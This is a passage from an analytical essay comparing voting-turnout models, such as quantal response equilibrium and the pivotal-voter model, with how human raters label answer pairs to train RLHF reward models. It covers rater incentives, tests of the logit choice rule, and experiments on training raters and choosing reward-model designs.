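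Repeated choices offer another way to tell duty from error. A person with a fixed sense of duty should use the same cutoff every time, whereas errors should move it at random. Most of Kuo and Wang's subjects changed their cutoffs often, so fixed duty is not the main source of the variation. But the changes weren't entirely random. Subjects raised their cutoff by about 3.5 points if their vote had been decisive the last time they were in the same party, so some of what a logit model would count as noise was a reaction to recent events.

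Individual behaviour is also less orderly than the averages suggest. Depending on the measure, 57 to 68 percent of subjects set higher cutoffs in close races, or higher cutoffs when they were in the smaller party. Kuo and Wang take this as support for the pivotal-voter model at the individual level, but the support is modest, because someone who chose cutoffs at random would show each pattern about half the time.

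There is fairly good evidence that error plays a part in laboratory turnout, and that people can over-vote without any sense of civic duty. It is much harder to conclude that duty plays no part in real elections. Subjects who choose between X and Y, in a group a computer has just assigned them to, have no cause to support and no civic norm to follow. Because the design removes duty almost completely, it is useful for measuring noise, but we can learn little about duty from it.

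The ethical model does worst in the laboratory but did best in real elections where voters cared about the outcome. Merlo and Palfrey cite studies by Stephen Coate, Michael Conlin and Andrea Moro of local referendums in Texas on whether to allow alcohol sales. The pivotal-voter model matched turnout in those referendums but predicted closer results than occurred, while the ethical model reproduced most features of the data.

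The estimate for altruism is limited in a different way, by the small size of the laboratory parties. Under Merlo and Palfrey's definition, altruism multiplies the value of a decisive vote by 1 − α + αM, where M is the number of people in the voter's party. With α = 0.004 and the largest laboratory party, 34 people, the value rises by 13 percent. With α = 0.001 it rises by about 3 percent, too little to detect in these data. But in a party of 50 million, the same α multiplies the value by about 50,000.

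This is the same weight as in Evren's example of an altruist who still finds it worth voting among 100 million people. Evren's altruists care about all citizens, not only their own party, but the arithmetic is similar. The laboratory estimate is only one standard error above zero and less than one standard error above 0.001. It therefore shows that altruism is unnecessary with 51 voters, but leaves open whether altruism matters in a national election.

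There is a similar gap between the laboratory experiment and Levine and Palfrey's claim that noise can account for turnout in mass elections. With λ = 7 and hundreds of millions of voters, the logit equilibrium gives a turnout of about 48 percent, close to actual American turnout. That figure comes mostly from the assumption that winning is worth 100 times the average cost of voting. If winning is worth 10 times the cost, the same λ gives 34 percent. In the experiment, winning was worth less than 4 times the average cost, and at that ratio turnout would be 17 percent.

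The calculation also measures λ per unit of benefit rather than per dollar, a choice that matters a great deal because laboratory payments are so small. Kuo and Wang paid one New Taiwan dollar for every 20 points, so winning one of their elections was worth about 17 US cents. A λ of 5.98 per 17 cents is about 36 per dollar. With a λ that high, practically nobody would make a $5 trip to the polls without a real chance of affecting the result. Neither experiment varied the prize for winning, so neither can show which conversion is right.

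## Choosing a label compared with deciding to vote

Every explanation of turnout tested in the laboratory concerns the decision whether to pay a cost to support a side. A rater choosing between two answers faces a different decision, although developers describe it with the same formula. The table compares the turnout game with ordinary paid labelling, in which a rater earns a fixed amount for each comparison.

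| | Turnout game | Paid labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Vote for one's own party or stay at home | Record A or B as the better answer |
| Benefit | A win for one's own party, worth 1 | Depends on why the rater cares which answer wins |
| Cost | c, which only voters pay | Reading time, about the same whichever answer the rater picks |
| Influence | π, the chance of making or breaking a tie | A small shift in the reward model's scores |
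| Other people | Fellow supporters and a rival party, whose turnout determines π | Other raters, whose labels train the same reward model |
| Error | Voting when c is above π/2, or abstaining when c is below it | Recording the worse answer as the better one |

A vote's chance of deciding an election corresponds fairly closely to a label's influence on the scores. A vote usually changes nothing and very occasionally changes the winner, whereas a label moves the scores a little every time. But someone who cares about average results would value a one-in-a-million chance of a win the same as a certain millionth of a win.

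The cost of voting has no real counterpart in labelling. In the turnout game, the cost c applies to voting but not to abstaining, and it is the only difference between them that remains when π goes to zero. Reading takes raters time too, but it doesn't favour A over B, so it cancels out of the choice. Labelling also has no rival parties. Raters who disagree about tone may pull the scores in different directions, but nobody has assigned them to sides or told them how large the sides are.

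Raters usually can't abstain either, because those under contract must answer to be paid. Ordinary users are closer to voters in this respect, since they can press a thumbs-up button or ignore it.

### Mistaken votes and mistaken labels

In the game that Merlo and Palfrey analysed, noise affects whether people vote, but anyone who votes, even by mistake, votes for the party they prefer.

Suppose 600 people prefer B, 400 prefer A, and both groups face the same costs. At the limiting turnout of 27 percent from the earlier example, B gets about 162 votes and A about 108, so B's share is 60 percent, the same as its share of the population. Even if λ were zero, half of each group would vote and B would win by about 300 to 200. Noise changes the size of the sample, but on average the sample still reflects what people want. (Different voting costs could distort the shares, but no individual vote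 would be for the wrong side.)

If the same 1,000 people are raters and each records their own preference correctly 73 percent of the time, B gets about 546 labels and A about 454, so a 20-point lead shrinks to 9 points. At λ = 0, the labels would split evenly whatever the raters thought. A developer could learn nothing about the raters' preferences from those labels, however many there were, whereas we could still learn a lot about the electorate from an election in which high turnout was caused entirely by mistakes.

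### Whether paid labelling is a game

In a quantal response equilibrium, a player's beliefs about other players matter only if the others' choices affect the payoffs from the player's own options, as they do in the battle of the sexes. A rater paid 50 cents per comparison earns that amount whatever labels the other raters choose, so the rater doesn't need beliefs about them. The equilibrium is then the logit rule applied to each rater separately. Goeree and colleagues call an individual decision "a trivial special case of a game".

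When payoffs are interdependent, Goeree and colleagues explain, each player responds to the others' errors, so noise can cascade and shift the whole distribution of choices. This can't happen among raters, because their pay is independent and one rater's carelessness gives another no reason to choose differently. We can therefore learn little about raters from the success of QRE in laboratory games, beyond what it shows about the logit rule itself.

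Merlo and Palfrey describe a similar simplification, in which people vote only for the sake of voting, whatever the pivot probability or the prize. They call this a non-equilibrium model and reject it immediately because it predicts the same turnout in every election, while turnout in the laboratory varied with the size of the electorate. The equivalent prediction for raters is that they are as accurate on a given pair in a dataset of 1,000 labels as in one of a million. This is much more plausible than constant turnout, since the rater sees the same two answers and earns the same fee in both cases.

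Labelling becomes a game under some payment schemes, such as paying raters to agree with each other. It also becomes one if raters care about the finished model, because the model depends on everyone's labels.

### Raters who care only about the trained model

A rater who wants only a better model, and doesn't care about pay, instructions or being right, is the closest counterpart to a voter with a purely instrumental motive. To predict what this rater would do, we need a voting model in which noise can also change which side a person chooses.

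*A Theory of Voting in Large Elections* (McKelvey and Patty, 1999) models voters who can choose any candidate or abstain, with a separate random shock for each action. Proposition 2 shows that if the candidates' positions stay fixed as the electorate grows, all the pivot probabilities go to zero. A voter then becomes equally likely to vote for each candidate, however much the voter prefers one of them.

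The proof assumes that no voter's stake in the result exceeds some fixed limit, however large the electorate. The shocks have no such limit, so every voter has at least some minimum chance of choosing each candidate. This randomness spreads out the possible margins as the electorate grows, so the chance of any exact margin, including a tie, goes to zero.

The expected gain from voting for one candidate rather than another is the value gap between them multiplied by the relevant pivot probabilities, so it goes to zero as those probabilities do. Only the shocks then decide the vote. McKelvey and Patty assume the shocks for all candidates come from the same distribution, so no candidate has an advantage.

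If voting has no average cost and the shock to abstaining also comes from that distribution, a third of the electorate votes for each of the two candidates and a third stays at home. Turnout is then two thirds, higher than the maximum of one half in the game where people can vote only for their own party. Similarly, purely instrumental raters with buttons for A, B and "tie" would eventually press each button a third of the time.

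To put numbers on this for labels, let v be what the rater would gain if every label went the right way rather than the wrong way. If N labels have equal influence on the model, getting one of them right is worth v/N, and the logit rule gives

accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−λv/N)).

If λv = 4, a rater whose label alone determined the result would be right 98 percent of the time. Accuracy falls to about 60 percent with 10 labels, 51 percent with 100 and 50.1 percent with 1,000. A thousand labels would then split 501 to 499 on average, while chance typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction. Collecting more labels would make the result less reliable. The better answer's expected lead would stay at about two labels, because each rater's accuracy moves closer to 50 percent as the number of raters grows, while the variation due to chance would increase.

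Majority rule gives each rater more influence. Suppose an odd number of raters, N, label the same pair, all of them want A to win, and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. A rater's label changes the result if the others split evenly. When everyone is close to choosing at random, the chance of an even split is about 0.8/√N, which shrinks much more slowly than 1/N.

For small x, the logit probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is about ½ + x/4. With λv = 4, each rater's accuracy is therefore at most about ½ + 0.8/√N. The expected margin is 2N times the amount by which accuracy exceeds ½, so it is at most about 1.6√N. It falls below this bound because an expected lead for A makes an even split less likely, which reduces each rater's influence. When accuracy and influence are consistent with each other, the expected margin is about 0.98√N. The standard deviation of the margin is close to √N,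 so the expected lead and the sampling noise grow at the same rate as N increases.

| Raters | Accuracy of each rater | Expected margin | Standard deviation of margin | Chance the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 65% | 3.3 | 3.2 | 85% |
| 101 | 55% | 9.9 | 10.0 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 51.6% | 31 | 32 | 84% |
| 100,001 | 50.2% | 311 | 316 | 84% |

The majority of 100,001 raters is no more accurate than the majority of 11, and any of these majorities is less accurate than one rater deciding alone. If each rater's accuracy had stayed at 55 percent, the majority of 100,001 would be practically certain to be right.

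McKelvey and Patty are more hopeful about elections. As the electorate grows, policy has less effect on each vote, but there are more votes, and candidates still have an incentive to adopt the policy with the greatest total benefit to voters. However, their candidates try to maximise the expected margin, so even a tiny expected advantage attracts them. A developer sees only one set of labels, not the expected margin, and under equal influence the noise in those labels would far exceed an expected lead of two.

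### What better-than-chance labels imply

Raters of large datasets agree with each other well over half the time, which purely instrumental raters of this kind would not do. Two raters who are each right 50.1 percent of the time would agree on 50.0002 percent of pairs. Developers also expect much more agreement than that. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a paper about reinforcement learning with human feedback, Coyne (2026) writes that when OpenAI chose raters for its 2022 model InstructGPT, it counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time.

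The instrumental account would need a much higher λ to explain accurate labels. With 100,000 equally influential labels, 75 percent accuracy requires λv to be about 110,000. Someone that precise would almost never make a mistake over anything worth even a ten-thousandth of v to them, and it would be odd for them to get a quarter of their labels wrong.

A better defence attributes the noise to raters' judgement of the answers, rather than to the acts of choosing A and choosing B as in the calculation above. Suppose raters misjudge how good the answers are, then reliably choose the one they judge better. The small influence of a label scales down the true value gap and the misjudgement equally, so it doesn't change which answer they choose. A rater who would be right 98 percent of the time with full control would be right just as often with a millionth of the control. This defence doesn't work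 for turnout because going to the polls takes the same time and effort however small π becomes, whereas a rater who has already read both answers can choose the one they judge better with no extra effort.

Reading the answers takes effort, however. If a better model is worth $100 to a rater and there are 100,000 equally influential labels, a correct label is worth a tenth of a cent, which hardly justifies a minute's reading. Martinelli (2003), in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, finds the same problem in elections, where each voter's investment in information falls to zero as the electorate grows. The election result can still favour the majority's interest, but only if the first bit of information takes almost no effort to acquire. A glance at two answers may take that little effort, and it may be enough to tell a good poem from gibberish, but it won't catch a subtle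 mistake in a long proof.

Labels that are better than chance therefore don't completely rule out instrumental motives. They are strong evidence for another motive when the right choice takes careful reading, or when the errors come from the act of choosing rather than from misjudging the answers.

Perhaps that other motive is altruism. The trained model may have many users, and a rater might care about all of them. If the rater gives each user's benefit the weight ψ = 0.001, as in the earlier example of Evren's altruistic voter, and 100 million users each gain v from a better model, the total is worth about 100,000v to the rater. With 100,000 labels, getting one right is worth about v, so at λv = 4 the rater is again right 98 percent of the time.

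Evren's result depends on uncertainty about the number of altruists, which keeps a voter's influence from shrinking faster than 1/n. If labels have equal influence, a rater's influence shrinks only as 1/N even without this uncertainty. McKelvey and Patty's theorem doesn't rule out altruism, because it assumes a limit on each voter's stake, and an altruist's stake grows with the number of people affected.

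But altruism alone leads to implausible predictions. With the same 100,000 labels, the rater's accuracy would fall from 98 to 51 percent if the product had one million users instead of 100 million. It would also fall to 51 percent if the product kept its 100 million users and the dataset grew to 10 million labels. Raters would need some idea of these numbers, and on small products they would do barely better than chance even when the answers were easy to compare.

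A developer could test whether altruism towards users explains raters' accuracy by telling some raters, truthfully, that a batch is for practice and will never train a model. Raters motivated only by altruism would have no reason to get those labels right, while raters motivated by pay or pride in their work would label about as carefully as before. Altruism is unlikely to be the main reason that labels are better than chance, though it may well make some raters more careful.

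### What a rater's payoff is

If influence on the model isn't the main motive, the u in the logit rule must represent something else, and pay is an obvious candidate. Suppose a developer checks one label in 20 and deducts $2 for each wrong one. Getting a label right is then worth 10 cents, regardless of the size of the dataset. That is a hundred times the tenth of a cent in the earlier example. But this still leaves open what the developer counts as right.

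Coyne distinguishes three roles a rater might have. In "extension", the rater stands in for the system's designers and tries to answer as they would. In "evidence", the rater provides information about something independent of the designers, such as a fact or the views of a community. In "authority", the rater is part of a representative group with some right to decide how the system should behave, which gives the designers a reason to follow the group's decision even if they disagree with it.

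In the earlier example, 73 of 100 raters chose the longer answer about the capital of France. If the raters' job is to extend the designers' judgement and the designers want longer answers, the other 27 labels are errors, even if those raters sincerely prefer short answers. If the raters are a representative sample and the aim is to learn what people like, those 27 labels correctly record a minority taste. If the group has the authority to decide, the 27 labels are votes on the losing side. The error rate is therefore 27 percent in the first case and possibly zero in the other two, although the labels are the same.

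InstructGPT is Coyne's clearest example of extension. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and they used a shared chat room to answer raters' questions about difficult cases. For such a rater, u(A) is roughly how likely the researchers are to approve of A. λ then measures both how carefully the rater works and how well the rater predicts the researchers' judgments.

The labels in Anthropic's 2022 project were closer to evidence. Anthropic mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and didn't filter them by how often they agreed. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd.

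Authority is the role most like voting. Coyne compares the group to a "mini-legislature" and suggests that asking raters, for example, whether the system should be able to produce a certain output would encourage them to think of themselves this way. It would also encourage them to think about the effect of their answers, which brings back the problem that each rater has very little influence. Members of a panel of thousands would need a sense of duty, or some other motive, to take each decision seriously. Coyne's case for authority depends on the group being representative and on the designers agreeing to be bound by its decisions, and most paid labelling meets neither condition.

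Coyne recommends different roles for different questions. Extension suits questions of style, because designers can reasonably decide whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. Evidence suits questions about medication doses, which have factual answers, and about offensive language, where the relevant fact is what a community thinks. Coyne favours authority for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election.

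Problems arise when raters don't know which role they have. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could think this meant applying company policy, their own standards or those of the community, and suggests that this confusion may partly explain why raters often disagree. In a logit curve fitted to the pooled labels, these different readings would appear as noise, even though each rater might be applying a single standard quite precisely.

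Even a weak motive can dominate when a person's choice has little influence on the outcome. Morgan and Vardy (2012), in *Mixed Motives and the Optimal Size of Voting Bodies*, study voters who want the group to decide correctly but also have an expressive motive. However weak the expressive motive is, a large body does no better than a coin flip unless the two motives hardly ever conflict. A slight liking for flattery or confident prose could affect raters in the same way. A rater who might resist that liking if their choice determined the whole model has little reason to do so when choosing one label in a million.

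Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek, in *When Voters Like to be Right*, find that rewarding each rater for getting their own label right can also fail. In their model, committee members benefit both from a correct group decision and from having voted correctly themselves. Even when these two rewards are perfectly aligned, the second can stop the committee from combining what its members know.

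A simple example with labels shows how this can happen. Suppose raters know that the longer answer is better 80 percent of the time, and that a quick reading identifies the better answer 70 percent of the time. If the reading favours the shorter answer, the chance that the longer one is nevertheless better is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63.

A rater who wants to be right should therefore choose the longer answer, however they judge the answers themselves. If every rater does this, each label is right 80 percent of the time, but a thousand labels are no more informative than the rule "longer is better". If the raters instead recorded their own judgments, each label would be right only 70 percent of the time, but a majority of 15 raters would be right 95 percent of the time, provided their mistakes were independent.

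## What a good logit fit to labels can and cannot show

If every rater picks the longer answer, a reward model that only counts words will fit the labels perfectly, whether or not the longer answers are better. A good fit supports a theory only if the theory could have failed to fit, so how strongly a good logit fit supports the logit rule depends on which patterns of labels the rule excludes.

### Shocks that fit any behaviour

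The objection that QRE can fit anything rests on a theorem. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok prove it in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2007), a draft of the article they published in 2008. They show that in any game with a finite number of options, any pattern of choices that gives every option a positive probability is a QRE for some set of shocks that each average zero. The shocks can be independent if their distributions are allowed to differ, or they can all follow the same distribution if they are allowed to be correlated.

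The proof is short for two options. Suppose answer A is worth 1 more than answer B, but raters choose B 90 percent of the time. A gets no shock, and B gets a shock of 1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1. B's average shock is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 13.5 = 0, as the theorem requires. Raters choose B whenever its shock is 1.5, because that exceeds the gap of 1, and this happens 90 percent of the time. To match another rate q, B's shock can be 1.5 with probability q and −1.5q/(1 − q) otherwise.

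Correlated shocks can have the same effect. Suppose A's shock is drawn uniformly from −7.5 to 7.5, and B's shock is 1.5 higher, wrapping round to the bottom of the range if it would exceed 7.5. B's shock then has the same distribution as A's. It wraps round one time in ten, because 1.5 is a tenth of the range, and B wins the other nine times.

Neither example involves a second player, and Haile and colleagues point out that their theorem covers a single chooser too.

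Goeree and colleagues reply, for single choosers as for games, that economists normally assume independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) shocks. The difference between two i.i.d. shocks is as likely to favour one option as the other. People therefore choose each of two equally valuable options half the time, and increasing the value of one can't make them choose it less. Whatever the exact distribution, they choose the better option at least half the time, so i.i.d. shocks can't explain the 90 percent for B.

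This reply works well for many laboratory games, but better for some than others. Haile and colleagues accept that logit shocks can be very restrictive when players have three or more options, because a single λ must then fit several probabilities. But they also describe a game with three options per player in which, unless the noise is very large, the logit rule gives one option almost no probability and allows almost any split between the other two, as long as the better one gets at least half.

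Goeree and colleagues add that the test is stricter when one model has to fit several treatments in an experiment, which they say is the norm. But Haile and colleagues wrote in 2007 that researchers typically estimated a new λ for each treatment. They also cited a 2002 auction study in which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey themselves formally rejected a fixed distribution of shocks. The reply therefore holds only to the extent that researchers keep λ fixed. Levine and Palfrey kept it fixed across electorates of different sizes, so the shortfall in predicted turnout with 51 voters counts as evidence against their model.

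### Precision and value are confounded

The logit rule can be rearranged as

ln(P/(1 − P)) = λ(u(A) − u(B)),

where P is the chance of choosing A. The left side is called the log-odds. With laboratory payoffs, the value gap is known and the observed choices give λ. If A pays 2 points more than B and subjects choose it 73 percent of the time, the log-odds are about 1 and λ is about 0.5 per point.

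Once λ is known, the same equation can recover a missing payoff. Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, tried this with data from simple two-player games that people played 200 times. Noti hid one payoff at a time and estimated it from the players' choices, using a λ of 1.05. QRE and three other behavioural models gave better estimates than Nash equilibrium, but they also made some large errors. A rival method, which assumes only that players tend to choose actions they will regret less, had a lower mean squared error.

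The payoffs in this test were not completely hidden, because the λ of 1.05 came from fitting the same games with every payoff visible. Similarly, Merlo and Palfrey hid the voting costs in their test but kept the prize for winning visible, which fixed the unit of value. Noti notes that nobody can run such a check on real-world data, where the true values are unknown.

Developers who collect preference labels are in that position. If 73 of 100 raters choose the longer answer about Paris, λ times the value gap is about 1. The gap could be 1 with a λ of 1, 10 with a λ of 0.1 if raters care a great deal but read carelessly, or 0.1 with a λ of 10 if they read closely but hardly care. More labels on this pair would make the 73 percent estimate more accurate, but they would not help separate λ from the gap.

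A single pair therefore always fits perfectly, since any rate between 0 and 100 percent corresponds to some value of the product. The i.i.d. assumption doesn't change this. It rules out a 90 percent win rate for an answer known to be worse, but a developer who sees B win 90 percent of the time will conclude that B is better.

Setting λ to 1, as developers do, is harmless if λ is the same for every rater and every kind of question. But suppose two poems differ in quality by the same amount as two mathematical proofs, and raters pick the better poem 95 percent of the time but the better proof only 60 percent of the time. The score gaps are then 2.9 for the poems and 0.4 for the proofs. The reward model would treat the difference between the proofs as about a seventh as important, only because raters found it harder to see.

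### What a third answer adds

The logit rule becomes testable when raters compare three answers in all three pairings. The value gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, so the log-odds must add up in the same way:

log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C).

Adding log-odds means multiplying odds. If A beats B 73 percent of the time, the odds are 0.73/0.27, or 2.7 to 1. If B also beats C 73 percent of the time, the odds for A over C under the logit model must be 2.7 × 2.7, or 7.3 to 1, which is 88 percent. If A actually beats C 75 or 95 percent of the time, no set of values can fit all three pairs.

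This test doesn't require knowledge of λ or the values, provided λ is the same for all three pairs. It becomes stricter as the number of answers grows. Ten answers make 45 pairs, but the model has only nine value gaps to adjust, so the other 36 rates are predictions.

The 88 percent figure depends only slightly on the shape of the curve. With normally distributed shocks, A would beat C 89 percent of the time, and telling the two curves apart would take a huge number of labels. The curves differ more in the tails. If A beats B and B beats C, each 95 percent of the time, C should beat A about once in 360 comparisons under the logit rule and about once in 2,000 under normal shocks.

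A much weaker assumption is that each rater ranks the three answers consistently, though raters may differ from one another. At most 27 percent of raters then put B above A, and at most 27 percent put C above B. Anyone who puts C above A must do at least one of these, so at most 54 percent of raters do, and A beats C at least 46 percent of the time. Any rate from 46 to 100 percent is therefore compatible with consistent rankings, but only 88 percent is compatible with the logit rule.

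Haile and colleagues recommend a test that doesn't depend on the logit rule, in which the researcher removes options and assumes that the shocks to the remaining ones stay the same. Suppose that in paired comparisons, C beats A 90 percent of the time and B 90 percent of the time. C loses to each of them at most 10 percent of the time, so raters who see all three answers must choose C at least 80 percent of the time. (The logit rule predicts 82 percent.) If they chose it only 70 percent of the time, a different curve couldn't explain the result, because the presence of other answers would be changing how raters judged C.

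Passing the additive test would not prove that raters make mistakes, because the shocks could be unseen tastes, as in McFadden's derivation. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, derive the Bradley–Terry model the same way, treating each rater's tastes as fixed biases for or against particular answers.

Sun and colleagues also address an apparent inconsistency in the additive rule. The logit rule needs the difference between two biases to be logistic, but the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. The A-B and B-C differences in bias are not independent, because both include the bias about B. If the biases about the three answers are independent Gumbel draws, all three differences are logistic and the log-odds add up exactly. In that case, the 12 percent of raters who prefer C to A may all be reporting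 their tastes correctly.

### Why most datasets cannot run the test

A developer who collects only one label per pair doesn't have the win rates that the additive test needs, because the observed rate for each pair is either 100 percent or zero.

Most datasets don't have the necessary trios of answers either. Sun and colleagues write that developers typically compare each answer with just one other, so N answers produce about N/2 comparisons. When all the pairs are separate, no answer has two opponents, so there is no trio to check. By contrast, in the public chatbot ranking that Sun and colleagues describe, people made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. Those data can test whether log-odds add up across models, but they measure a chatbot's average performance rather than the value of an individual answer.

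If each answer in the 20,000 pairs had its own freely adjustable score, the model could fit every label perfectly by making the winner's score far higher than the loser's, but it couldn't score a new answer. Real reward models avoid this because a neural network calculates the score from the text, so similar answers get similar scores. The developer can then check the model's predictions on labels left out of training.

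Comparing predicted and actual choice rates on new pairs tests the network and the logit rule together. Suppose the model predicts that raters will choose the favoured answer in 73 percent of a group of new pairs, but they choose it in only 65 percent. The network may have misjudged the answers, or raters' errors may not follow the logit curve. A match is just as hard to interpret, because a flexible network may be able to compensate for the wrong curve by stretching or squeezing its scores.

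A developer could run the additive test by paying for many repeated labels on a few trios. If the observed rates are 73 percent for A over B and 73 percent for B over C, the logit rule predicts 88 percent for A over C. With 100 labels per pair, an observed rate of 80 percent for A over C would be within sampling error of that prediction, because all three rates are uncertain. With 1,000 labels per pair, the same result would be strong evidence against the logit rule.

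### Telling people the true reward

Another approach is to give people known values and see how they label. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught people recruited online to play a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50. An ordinary step cost $1 and a step on brick cost $2, while a coin added $1 and a roadblock subtracted $1. The subjects then compared pairs of short driving clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

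They used these to compare two accounts of what makes a clip good. The usual assumption in this kind of training is that people look at "partial return", the total reward earned in the clip. The alternative is "regret", which is how far the driving in the clip falls short of the best possible driving from the same starting point. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, a follow-up from 2023, gives an example in which two clips both have a partial return of −2, but one has a regret of 4. If each step costs 1, a van that takes two steps towards its destination and a van that takes two steps away both lose 2. The second van has the regret of 4 because it has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Partial return predicts an even split between these clips, while regret predicts that people will prefer the van going the right way.

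Knox and colleagues put each quantity into the logit rule, with its own best-fitting λ, and measured how well it predicted preferences left out of the fitting. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, where lower is better. These losses mean that the models typically gave probabilities of 50, 54 and 57 percent to the choice a person made. When the difference in partial return was held constant, people still cared about where the van ended up.

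If Knox and colleagues had tested only partial return, they would have found a logit model that clearly beat chance, and might have concluded that people valued clips by their partial return. They told subjects the reward, but that did not determine u, because people can use the same reward to judge a clip in more than one way. The comparison gives little evidence about the curve itself, since both models assumed it was logit.

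A good fit can also leave open which plan is best under the reward. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and someone adds 2 to it. Clips of equal length gain the same amount, so the partial-return model predicts the same labels as before. But each step now has a reward of 1, and the best plan is to drive around forever without reaching the destination. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model doesn't have this problem, because changing the best plan also changes the regret of each clip.

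### Making people fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people could learn to label the way a model assumes. They used the same kind of delivery game and taught every subject the true reward. Some subjects then saw the partial return or regret of each clip as they labelled. Others had lessons in calculating one of these quantities and practised with feedback. A third set of groups had no special training but answered a reworded question. The table shows how often people chose the clip that the target rule ranks higher.

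| Intervention | Target rule | People in treated and control groups | Control labels matching the rule | Treated labels matching the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Display the quantity | Regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teach the rule | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Teach the rule | Regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
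| Teach the rule, then change the game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Teach the rule, then change the game | Regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Reword the question | Partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

These percentages count how often people picked the clip with the higher partial return or lower regret, so they don't depend on the logit curve. In every control group, regret matched people's choices better than partial return did, as in the earlier experiment.

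Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised agreement with partial return by 10 points. The groups were small, and the statistical tests treated labels from the same person as independent, so the smaller differences deserve little weight. But teaching subjects partial return had a large effect, even after they switched to a different game.

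Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the lessons did more than help people understand the reward and make fewer errors, which would amount to a higher λ. A group that only understood the reward better should have fitted both models better than the other groups did, but each group fitted best under the model it had learned.

The training could work without changing what people wanted. Subjects rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 for never to 7 for always. The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return, although the two groups followed their rules equally often. The final labelling question also asked the partial-return group directly which path had the highest score so far, so they may have been reporting a calculation rather than a preference.

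Better-fitting labels did not always produce a better reward function either. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained a partial-return model on labels from people who had learned partial return, the resulting rewards led to comparatively poor driving. They attribute this to the model's inability to detect a constant added to the reward at every step. The interventions improved the learned rewards in most of the other experiments, so training raters can be useful. But a developer who trains raters to follow a model can't treat the good fit as evidence that the model describes what the raters value.

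Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the contrast between partial return and regret mostly disappears when raters compare single chatbot answers, because there is no sequence of steps to judge. Instructions probably still influence these comparisons. A rater taught that "helpful" means "detailed" may label very consistently without sharing that view.

### Whether reward models need Bradley–Terry

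Sun and colleagues argue that the exact curve may matter less than this discussion suggests. To choose the best of several answers, a reward model needs only to rank them correctly. If the true values are 1, 2 and 3, scores of 1, 2 and 100 lead to the same choice, although they imply very different rates of disagreement among raters.

They therefore propose a simpler alternative to Bradley–Terry. The developer splits each pair into two examples, one answer labelled a winner and the other a loser, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers. An answer's score is the classifier's confidence that it is a winner.

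Sun and colleagues compared the classifiers with Bradley–Terry in more than 12,000 runs, using existing reward models in place of human raters. They made the simulated raters err according to the logit rule and varied the precision so that between 5 and 38 percent of labels were wrong. Each trained reward model picked the best of 500 answers. The classifiers generally picked better answers, and continued to do so as the labels became noisier, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong.

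This result is surprising because the simulated errors followed exactly the rule that Bradley–Terry assumes, yet it still wasn't the better method with a limited number of noisy labels. Equally, Bradley–Terry's success in a real system would be weak evidence that raters' errors are logit. The experiment didn't include errors of a different shape, so it can't show how either method would perform with them.

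Knowing the order of outcomes is not enough for every purpose. Knox and colleagues give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win r or lose 10. Raters who compare the outcomes without error will always prefer winning to the safe action and the safe action to losing, whether r is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if r is more than 10.

Raters' errors can reveal the difference. With λ = 0.1, raters prefer safety to losing 73 percent of the time. They prefer winning to safety 71 percent of the time if r is 9 and 75 percent if r is 11. This comparison works with any i.i.d. shocks, because the larger gap must produce the higher rate. If the chances of winning and losing were unequal, the developer would need to know the shape of the curve to work out whether the gamble was worthwhile. A system that takes actions with uncertain results therefore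 requires a more informative reward model than one that picks among finished answers.

Even getting the order right depends on an assumption about raters. Sun and colleagues assume that a rater is right at least half the time on any pair, and more often when the gap is larger. I.i.d. shocks guarantee the first part, but it can fail if most raters prefer long answers. If 90 percent of raters choose a worse answer because it is longer, both Bradley–Terry and the classifier will tend to learn that it is better, and more labels of the same kind will only reinforce the error.

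## Whether raters' errors follow the logit curve

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, call the choice rule that raters follow "essentially an empirical question". Researchers can't plot raters' errors against the real gap between two answers, because nobody knows the true value of a poem or a summary. But they can show raters the same pair twice, swap the order of the answers or compare one group of raters with another, and check the results against what the logit rule implies.

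### Telling error from disagreement

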